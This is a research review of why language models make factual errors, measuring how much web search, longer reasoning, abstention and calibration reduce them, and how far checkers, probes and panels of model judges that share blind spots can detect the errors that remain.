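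Comparing models at the same coverage would give better evidence. Suppose several companies' models each answered 90% of a fixed set of questions, and their selective error stopped falling at 5% even as they became larger and received more training. If the same limit appeared with different training methods and was higher for rarer facts, a floor of the kind Kalai and Vempala describe would be a plausible explanation. The leaderboards mostly report one combination of coverage and error per model setting, but testers could collect the needed data by stating different penalties for errors, as Kalai and colleagues did with SimpleQA.

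The results so far show no such limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error rate of 22%, down from its predecessor's 40%, at nearly the same accuracy. The best models' accuracy has also risen, from 39% on the original AA-Omniscience in November 2025 to 56% a few months later, so models need to guess or decline on a smaller share of questions.

A small floor would be hard to detect at this stage. Suppose an error rate starts at 16% and halves every year. After two years it is 4%, and after four years 1%. If there is a floor of 2% and only the part above it halves, the rate is 5.5% after two years and 2.9% after four. A test with 3,000 questions could distinguish 4% from 5.5%, because its margin of sampling error at those rates is less than one percentage point. But the test would have to stay the same for two years, and the original AA-Omniscience lasted only 11 months. More generally, Stanford HAI's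 *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that models master within months tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years.

If a tester keeps replacing the questions that models have learned to answer, the error rate may stay level for years while the models improve, which can look like a floor. Faulty answer keys have a similar effect. Fan and colleagues report that about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so a perfect model would still appear to be wrong about 3% of the time. They also report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1%, so more than half of its errors could be mistakes in the test.

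Automated graders also make errors. In a check of more than 120 claims, the HalluHard grader disagreed with the consensus of two postgraduate students on 12% of its verdicts about whether a source supported a claim. The students disagreed with each other on 7.5%. A 12% disagreement rate makes little difference when comparing 84% with 54%, but such a grader could not show whether a model's true error rate was 2% or zero.

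## How much of the error each explanation accounts for

A measured error rate combines errors with different causes. Researchers can estimate how much each cause contributes by applying a remedy and counting the wrong answers that disappear. The table lists the main explanations and their remedies.

| Explanation | Key assumption | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical: the training text rarely or never gives the fact | The model is calibrated and can't infer the fact | Add the fact to the training text, or let the model look it up | Someone must have recorded the fact, and the model may misread it |
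| Memory: the model has too few bits for each fact | The facts are arbitrary | A larger model, extra training on the facts, or an outside file | Higher running costs, or a file that someone must keep complete |
| Computation: the answer takes more steps than the model performs | Time is limited, or no program can answer every case | Longer reasoning or running code; abstention for undecidable questions | Time and money |
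| Breadth: the model goes beyond its training text | Valid examples don't settle what else is valid | Fewer new statements, or feedback on false ones | Less variety |
| Chosen guessing: the model could decline but answers | Tests and training don't penalize wrong answers | Rewards or instructions for declining | Some right answers lost |

Breadth matters little on a factual test, where each question has one right answer.

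### Web search

Fan and colleagues tested two models on the HalluHard questions, first without web search and then with it. The table shows the share of claims that failed (for programming, the share of answers).

| | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34% → 36% | 75% → 53% | 74% → 49% | 32% → 16% | 54% → 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% → 33% | 84% → 30% | 86% → 29% | 26% → 29% | 60% → 30% |

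Search removed about 29% of GPT-5.2's failures and half of Claude's. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law and Claude did slightly worse in programming. Both differences could be due to chance, since each figure comes from at most 1,500 claims or 600 answers, but search clearly didn't help much in either case.

Most of the remaining failures came from reading sources rather than finding them. On the research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6%, but the cited source still didn't support 52% of its claims. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

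*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models also often retrieve relevant evidence but answer from the short snippets in the search results without opening the sources. These answers are more likely to be out of date and to carry citations that don't support them. Giving the model the evidence directly reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them. Measurements inside the models suggest one reason is that the retrieved answer can rank above the outdated one in the upper layers of the network but below it in the final layers.

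Search is more clearly harmful when a question has no answer. According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), search makes models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining unanswerable ones, such as those with a false premise. A model that would otherwise have said that nobody knows may search, find related pages and attempt an answer. The problem was worst in reasoning models, in long conversations and when the search results were poor.

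Some errors also remain in everyday use. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the claims by GPT-5-thinking were incorrect, as were 9.6% of those by the faster GPT-5-main. The chart doesn't include results without browsing, so it doesn't show how many errors browsing prevented.

### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning helps much more in some tests than in others. In HalluHard, it lowered the average failure rate of GPT-5 from 72% to 65%, while DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one (77% against 76%). *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models in an artificial world whose facts the testers control. On its hardest tasks, reasoning lowered the rate of false statements from 19.5% to 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 20.0% to 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

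Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning had a much larger effect on short factual questions in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and first tested whether a model had stored each one by giving it the text that comes before the fact in the article and having it complete the sentence or answer a question. They then asked about the fact without the article, in both directions and with two wordings each. For example, they asked which bassist formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again and, in reverse, which band he formed with them. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it got each of the four questions right in more than half of its gradable attempts.

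In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Each fact takes only one lookup, so there is little to work out. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model reach what it has already learned. This may depend on training. When prompted to think step by step, the Gemma 3 models, which weren't trained to reason, were more likely to get at least one attempt right but less likely to be right consistently.

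The smaller effect in HalluHard makes sense because its questions require long answers with citations, and longer reasoning leads models to make more claims.

### Instructions to decline

Kalai and colleagues showed with SimpleQA that stating a penalty for errors changes how often models guess, but cautious instructions seem to do little about the errors a model makes most confidently. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a cautious prompt and four other methods that leave the model unchanged, such as asking it to correct its answer or comparing repeated answers. Among wrong answers to which the model gave an average token probability of at least 95%, the methods removed at most about 8%, while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. When the researchers sampled each question ten more times, the models repeated the identical wrong answer in 68% of cases.

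These were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. A stricter prompt might also remove more errors, along with more right answers. But an instruction to decline when unsure is unlikely to prevent wrong answers to which the model assigns a probability close to 1.

### Calibration after post-training

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound guarantees errors in a deployed model only if the model is still fairly well calibrated after post-training. OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 suggested that it wasn't, and tests of newer models have given similar results.

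In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration for the meaning of an answer instead of its exact words. They sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-training with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration, and so did chains of reasoning, even in base models.

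Their explanation builds on the idea that pretraining removes any miscalibration that is easy to correct. To correct miscalibration, the model must predict, before it begins to write, how likely it is to give a certain answer. That is hard when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet.

Huang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of five models on about 22,000 factual questions. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by the probability the model gave them and averaged the gap between probability and accuracy across the groups. As before, a confident error is a wrong answer to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%.

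| | Calibration error, before → after post-training | Confident errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.10 → 0.38 | 97 → 1,366 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.04 → 0.40 | 50 → 1,768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 → 0.26 | 38 → 596 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.02 → 0.26 | 56 → 560 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.07 → 0.37 | 104 → 2,061 |

Some of this change comes from the chat format. Earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in that format, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes. Huang and colleagues removed it for three models and found fewer confident errors, but still at least four times as many as in the base models. They attribute most of the increase to the changed parameters. That is doubtful for Llama 3 8B, which made 637 confident errors with the format and 108 without it, while its base model made 18. The distinction hardly matters to chatbot users,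 since the chat format is part of the product.

Tests of the latest models mostly use the confidence a model states in words. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in nearly all its answers but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence followed accuracy much more closely in five reasoning models (an average correlation of 0.94) than in other models (0.48). But reasoning can also create false certainty. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error on logic problems rose from 0.34 before it solved them to 0.47 afterwards. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that calibration did not steadily improve with newer releases, since the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite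 was the worst-calibrated model it tested.

None of these figures can be subtracted directly from the singleton rate, because the theorem concerns how closely a model's output matches the distribution of real text, while these tests compare confidence with accuracy. But if the theorem's miscalibration term were also about 0.26, it would exceed a singleton rate of 20%, and the theorem would no longer imply that the model makes any errors.

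The errors don't go away when the guarantee no longer applies. Post-training could make a model miscalibrated by teaching it to decline when it lacks a fact, but the models in the table became miscalibrated by growing more certain of wrong answers. The calibration theorem therefore explains well why a base model makes up arbitrary facts, but we can learn little from it about how many a deployed model must make up.

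Developers can also restore a model's ability to judge its answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on the same data in different ways. Its calibration error was 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and 0.135 after more reinforcement learning. Restoring this ability doesn't make the lower bound apply again, because the model can use it to decline to answer more often than people do in real text.

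### Errors that no theorem predicts

Some errors arise even though the model has the information, the memory and the time to answer. Kelly and colleagues found that models occasionally fail easy questions they usually get right. Models also fail to recall facts they have stored. Without reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 83% of direct questions about its stored facts but only 74% of reverse ones. On multiple-choice questions, models recognized the right answer to a reverse question about as easily as to a direct one, so they had stored the link between the two names. Rewording the questions made no significant difference.

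Rare facts show a similar pattern. A model short of memory should fail to store many of them, but Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, compared with 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Recall without reasoning differed much more, at 63% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 85% from the most-visited ones.

False training data are another source of error. The main theorems on arbitrary facts assume that the training text is true, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* puts error rates in training text at 2–3%. The paper also reports that more than half of the data are stale after six months, which can only apply to facts that change quickly. Retrieval can correct both problems if the retrieved source is right and current, but it adds the risk that the model will misread the source.

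### Dividing one model's failures

In the Wikipedia test, GPT-5 without reasoning failed on 38.5% of the facts. The table divides these failures by explanation, with margins that cover only sampling error.

| What happened to the fact | Share of all facts | Share of failures | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stored, and not known even with reasoning | 4.0% | 10% (±2) | Statistical or memory |
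| Not stored, but known with reasoning | 0.8% | 2% (±1) | Statistical or memory |
| Stored, but known only with reasoning | 21.5% | 56% (±3) | Computation |
| Stored, but not known even with reasoning | 12.2% | 32% (±3) | None of the theorems |

**Statistical and memory errors** together account for about 12% of the failures. The test can't separate them, so either share could be anywhere from zero to 12%. Memory errors probably make up the larger share, because developers likely trained the model on Wikipedia. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% to 23% as the models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

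The combined share may also be too low. The storage test gives the model about 100 words of the article, and the model might infer a fact from them that it hasn't stored. If this happened with one in ten of the facts in the last two rows, the unstored share would rise to 21%.

More computation fixes 56% of the errors, which are **computational** in that sense. But the theorem on single passes concerns questions that need several lookups in a row, so it doesn't explain why GPT-5 has to reason to recall these facts, which need only one.

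**Failures of recall that reasoning doesn't fix** make up the remaining 32%. Many of these facts may still be retrievable. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave two smaller models the first token of the right answer. This hint fixed about 60% of the failures that reasoning could also fix, and 27–34% of those it couldn't. But the hint also rules out most wrong answers, so some of these successes were probably lucky guesses.

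**Chosen errors** don't have a separate row, because the instructions were only to give a short answer and the test didn't reward declining. The best estimate comes from SimpleQA, where the consistency check removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers and a third of Claude Opus 4.5's. If the same range applies here, GPT-5 could have avoided between a third and two-thirds of its failures by declining, though it would also have lost some right answers.

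These shares are percentages of facts rather than of answers. A fact counts as a failure if the model gets even one of its four questions wrong too often, so a user who asks one question will get wrong answers less than 38.5% of the time. The facts also come from an encyclopedia, and the unstored share would be far larger for strangers' birthdays. Because Wikipedia supplies the reference answers, a model that repeats an error from Wikipedia counts as correct.

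### Why the shares overlap

Reasoning would remove 58% of GPT-5's failures, and abstention perhaps two-thirds. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap, and search would remove many of the same failures too. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 got 44% of the questions wrong without search, but at most 5% with both search and reasoning.

The shares overlap because one error can have several remedies. If GPT-5 names the wrong bassist, it could have avoided the error by reasoning for longer, looking him up or declining to answer. Researchers who test each remedy separately would count that error three times. One remedy can also change how much another is used. On HalluHard's short questions, GPT-5.2 declined more often when it reasoned, so some of the benefit of reasoning came from abstaining. Other errors need two remedies at once, such as a search to find the right paper and enough reasoning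 to read it properly, so testing either one alone would show no benefit.

Suppose reasoning alone removes 56 of 100 errors, abstention alone removes 68, and both together remove 80. Reasoning then accounts for 56 errors if researchers apply it first, but only 12 if they apply it second. Abstention accounts for 68 if applied first and 24 if applied second. Averaging over the two orders gives 34 for reasoning and 46 for abstention, which add up to the 80 that both remove. This is a fair way to divide the credit, but it requires testing the remedies together, and the published studies mostly test one at a time.

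A better experiment would start with two models of different sizes, trained on the same text, in which the researchers know how often each fact appears. Errors on facts that never appear would be statistical, while errors on frequent facts that only the larger model avoids would point to the smaller model's limited memory. The researchers would then ask every question under all eight combinations of with or without search, longer reasoning, and a stated penalty for errors. In a further condition, they would put the correct page in the prompt, to separate misreading a source from failing to find it. They could also plant some false facts in the training text and count how often the models repeat them.

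Asking the questions would be fairly cheap, since Calderon and colleagues put the cost of a full Wikipedia test of one leading model at about $500. Training the models would cost far more, but companies that release a model in several sizes may already have suitable models and the training text needed to count the facts.

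## Whether a checker can find the remaining errors

Most safeguards against false statements depend on checking an answer before anyone acts on it. They work best when checking is easier than answering. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number can be extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can confirm the result by multiplying them. But if a model guesses a stranger's birthday, a checker that doesn't know the date and can't look it up is no more able than the model to tell whether the guess is right.

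A checker's miss rate is the share of errors it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers it flags. A checker that flags everything has a miss rate of zero, so neither rate means much without the other.

### Learning to detect errors from true examples

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) uses the same setting as Kleinberg and Mullainathan. The true statements form one language from a numbered list, and an adversary reveals its strings one at a time. A detector sees these strings and can also check whether the model can output any given string. At each step it judges whether the model can output anything false, and it succeeds if only finitely many of its judgements are wrong.

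Karbasi and colleagues prove that error detection is possible for exactly those families whose languages an algorithm can identify from examples. If an algorithm can identify the true language, a detector can search for a string that the model can output but the language does not contain. Conversely, an algorithm can use a working detector to identify the language by running it on each candidate as if the candidate were a model's output. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks a true string, and the detector eventually flags every candidate that contains a false one, so the first candidate to pass both tests is the true language.

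The family made up of "all whole numbers" and every "i and above" shows why detection can fail. Suppose the model can output any whole number. The adversary again starts at 0 and reveals the next negative number each time the detector reports that the model can output falsehoods. The detector has to keep reporting this, because the truth may be "0 and above", then "−1 and above", and so on. But every whole number turns out to be valid, so it has wrongly accused the model infinitely often. (Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a different family, the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. That example is mistaken, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers shown eventually identifies the language.)

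Checking is therefore harder than generating in this setting, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can generate valid strings for every such list of languages. The algorithm can keep to a small, safe part of the language, while a checker has to judge whatever the model produces. The bound by Kalai and colleagues seems to imply the opposite, because it makes a model's error rate in generating text at least about twice its error rate in judging it. But that bound concerns calibrated models, which have to cover what real text covers and so can't restrict themselves in this way.

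Labelled false examples remove the obstacle. If the adversary must eventually show every string, labelled true or false, the detector can check whether the model can output each string labelled false. It never flags an accurate model but eventually flags an inaccurate one. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training checkers on errors that experts have labelled.

The support is limited, because their detector recognises only falsehoods that someone has already labelled. A practical checker has to learn from a sample of errors and recognise new ones, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a checker needs and whether it can work when some labels are wrong. Their negative result also concerns judging everything a model could output. For a single statement, a detector could answer "false" until the statement appears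 among the true examples. It would eventually be right, but until then it would reject every true statement it had not yet seen.

### Comparing several answers

The simplest practical method is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. Semantic entropy (Farquhar and colleagues, 2024) measures how much they disagree. A program groups the answers by meaning, finds the share p in each group, and adds up −p ln p over the groups. If ten answers split into groups of five, three and two, the result is 1.03. If all ten agree, it is 0. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that grouping by meaning stops different wordings of one correct answer from looking like uncertainty.

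Comparing repeated samples can reveal an error when a model lacks a fact and its guesses vary. But *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a wrong association concentrates its probability on the wrong answer, so its samples agree. In a pilot study in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of Llama 3 8B's false answers were identical in all ten samples. Semantic entropy gives these answers the same score as correct answers that the model repeats every time, so no threshold can separate them. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also describes models that give a wrong answer with high certainty even though other tests show that they can produce the right one.

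*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether agreement among a model's answers can filter out errors, using 50 samples for each question. On the science questions in GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so agreement hardly helped. By these figures, a checker that flagged every answer with less than 80% agreement would miss about 71% of the errors and flag about 17% of the correct answers. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step, it would miss about 39% of the errors and flag about 27% of the correct answers.

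Both models are old, and the questions were multiple choice. Ding found that some of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions, which can't happen with open questions. But the results show that a more consistent model can be harder to check in this way, even if it is no more accurate.

Long answers cause a further problem, because a model builds on what it has already written. Once it has stated that a composer studied in Vienna, for instance, an invented Viennese teacher may be the natural continuation in every sample. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy in four small Qwen3 models was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. The later claims were nearly four times as numerous as the first ones.

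### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier whose input is the numbers a model computes internally while processing an answer. Developers run the model on answers labelled true or false and record the numbers h at a chosen layer. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for false answers and low for true ones. A trained probe needs only one answer to compute a score, but training it requires labelled errors.

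Researchers usually report a detector's performance as its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Detectors with the same AUROC can have different miss rates, so the table gives approximate miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%, assuming that the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width.

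| AUROC | Miss rate | Undetected errors, if 2% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 90% | 1.8% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 1.5% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 0.9% |
| 0.987 | 7% | 0.1% |

Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would therefore miss many errors. Of 10,000 answers, it would flag about 113 of the 200 wrong ones and 490 of the 9,800 correct ones, so about four in five of its warnings would be false alarms.

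Some probes have scored higher. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.90–0.93 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA. Sampling methods did not exceed 0.55 on any of the paper's tests. However, near-perfect scores can come from the way a test was built. *PARALLAX* (2026) found this in MedHallu, a medical test whose answers were written by GPT-4 with access to the reference answers. A detector could score perfectly on it by picking up similarities in wording, without recognising errors.

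Results on unfamiliar data are also much worse. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that several such detectors performed close to chance on data unlike their training data. How well a detector generalizes also depends on its training examples. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained on long answers had an AUROC less than 0.05 below that of probes made for short questions when both were tested on short questions. Probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, even with more training data. Developers who pay experts to label errors should therefore have them label the kind of text the model will write in use.

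It isn't clear that probes are better than simpler signals. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), for every model with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output was a better guide to errors than a probe. The probe's advantage was that it could warn of errors before the model wrote anything.

### Checking against sources

A source-based checker, such as the HalluHard grader, looks for documents that support each claim in an answer. It can catch an error that the model makes every time, because the evidence comes from outside the model. It also avoids the memory limit that Guo and Li proved for checkers without outside information.

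*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) shows how much good evidence can help a checker. It tested detectors on questions about scientists that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong even though it could answer separate questions about the relevant facts. Detectors that used only the model's internal activity had an AUROC of 0.57–0.66, and those based on uncertainty had 0.53–0.58. A checker with complete and correct profiles of the scientists reached 0.987.

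Few real checkers have complete and correct information on every question. With web search, a checker may fail to find the right page or misread it, and the HalluHard grader disagreed with people on 12% of its verdicts about whether a source supported a claim. Karpowicz distinguishes support from truth. A program can often check whether an answer stays within the evidence, but a supported answer is still false if the source is wrong. A strict checker will also wrongly flag true answers about things nobody has written down, such as what most people ate for lunch.

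### Asking a second model

When no source is available, a second model can check an answer. It can judge the answer directly, or a program can measure how low a probability the second model gives to the answer's words. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used such probabilities to detect errors on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. In 12 of 15 pairs of models, this method worked better than measuring the answering model's own uncertainty.

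Comparing a model's answers with those of other models can reveal some of the errors that repeated sampling misses, but only if the other models don't make the same mistakes. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that other models disagreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, even among the 5% of answers that varied least between samples.

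### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right, so overall agreement doesn't show whether they share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. Among 71 models on HELM, a collection of tests, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. This agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

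Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong option another 0.3% of the time, for a total of 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, their CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so two models that barely differ don't count as completely opposed.

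Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. Models also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B correct, compared with 67% for the more accurate Llama 3.1 70B.

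Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and two of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. These figures imply that when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. For five smaller open-weight models, with an average accuracy of 66% and an error correlation of 0.20, the figure is about 47%.

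Better models still share fewer errors. Two of the smaller models would both be wrong on about 16% of the pairs, compared with about 5% for two of the leading models. But as models improve, the checker finds a smaller share of the errors that remain. The cause is unclear. Hossain and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning on preferences makes errors more similar, and found that it slightly reduced the correlation.

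Some shared errors may come from a wrong answer key, which makes models that all answer correctly appear to make the same mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this on questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Its audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong reference answers, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

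### Adding more checkers

If errors were independent, a large panel of models would be extremely reliable. A common way to measure how far a panel falls short is to calculate how many independent judges would give as much information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study, the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4 independent judges. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent judges at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the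 models' errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Voting can do worse than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting can't identify which one. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

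Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on the competition problems in MATH-500. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, so it is imprecise. If it is right, no vote among these models could have been correct on more than 94.8% of the problems.

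### What shared blind spots do to the error rate

Suppose 2% of a model's answers are wrong. A checker that misses 10% of errors leaves 0.2% of answers wrong and undetected. If the checker shares many of the model's blind spots and misses 50% of its errors, it leaves 1%, or five times as many. Developers who measured the 10% miss rate on errors from other sources would not notice the difference, so they need to test a checker on errors by the model it will check. The 50% figure is realistic because the leading judges in Hossain and colleagues' study shared about 60% of their errors, although those judges were choosing the better of two responses, which is a different task from checking facts.

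A second checker reduces the error rate further, but the benefit again depends on correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one checker misses 10% of errors and another misses 5%, both miss 0.5% of errors when their misses are independent. The share that both miss can't exceed 5%, which it reaches if the weaker checker misses everything that the better one misses. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the written verdicts of open-weight models. If the two checkers' misses had that correlation, both would miss about 2.1% of errors.

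| | Combined miss rate | Undetected errors, if 2% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One checker, few shared blind spots | 10% | 0.2% |
| One checker, many shared blind spots | 50% | 1% |
| Two checkers, independent errors | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Two checkers, correlation of 0.25 | 2.1% | 0.04% |
| Two checkers, greatest possible overlap | 5% | 0.1% |

Choosing checkers from different model families helped only slightly, if at all, in tests by Gorbett and colleagues. When they used one type of probe as the checker, pairing different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both checkers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. The gains are limited because, according to the formula, about half of the shared errors would occur even without correlation, since both checkers make mistakes.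 A more accurate checker can therefore be a better choice than one from a different family.

### Finding errors that checkers share

How long models take to agree can reveal some shared errors. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), several models answered medical questions over repeated rounds until they agreed. Their final agreement was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the answer was wrong 13.4% of the time when they agreed at once, and 58.2% of the time when they took until the fourth round.

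Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two checkers that both accept both claims share an error. This gives a minimum rate of shared errors even when no one knows which claims are true. However, it misses every case in which both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their verdicts are then consistent. Suppose two checkers both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The test proves 6 shared errors and can miss the other 4. Checkers trained to be consistent will rarely contradict themselves, so the test reveals the least about them, even though they seem the most reliable.

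Labelled examples can help a checker find these hidden errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims among those that two models had both accepted. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on the kinds of claims it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on new datasets.

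## Designing safeguards for an error rate above zero

Checkers that share blind spots with a model leave some of its errors undetected, so anyone who deploys the model has to decide how many errors to accept and how to limit the harm they do. Theorists who study hallucination give different advice, partly because they disagree about where the errors come from.

### What each position recommends

Xu and colleagues write that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids. These include guardrails, which are rules that constrain the model's output, and fences, which are lists of critical tasks that people never fully automate. They also want people to take part in decisions about human life because such decisions call for empathy and ethical judgement, a reason that would hold even if the model made no errors.

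Banerjee and colleagues argue that fact-checking can't eliminate errors either. Their proofs don't establish this for any particular system, but it is sensible to plan for each check to fail sometimes.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the mainstream tests that reward guessing. They note that OpenAI's guidelines rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but the guidelines give no numbers. A developer therefore still has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

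Suzuki and colleagues compare hallucination to the errors that engineers accept in data compression. Suppose someone records 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. A 558-bit code can give a separate label to every sequence with up to 130 heads, which covers about 99.9% of recordings. The code fails on all other sequences, which outnumber the labelled ones by more than 2⁴⁴⁰ to one but come up only about once in 1,000 recordings. Claude Shannon proved that with longer recordings the failure rate can be as low as an engineer likes, using little more than 0.47 bits per flip. Suzuki and colleagues would treat rare hallucinations the same way, though they accept that the tolerable probability depends on the use.

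The comparison is imperfect because a compression program can detect a sequence that has no label and send it uncompressed, while a language model often can't detect a question it will get wrong.

Suppose a pharmacy wants to use a model to answer questions about doses. If it followed Xu and colleagues' advice, a pharmacist would approve every answer, however low the measured error rate. Under Kalai and colleagues' advice, the model would answer alone when its confidence was high enough and pass other questions to the pharmacist. Under Suzuki and colleagues' advice, the pharmacy would choose a tolerable rate of wrong doses, then improve the data and the algorithm until the system met that rate.

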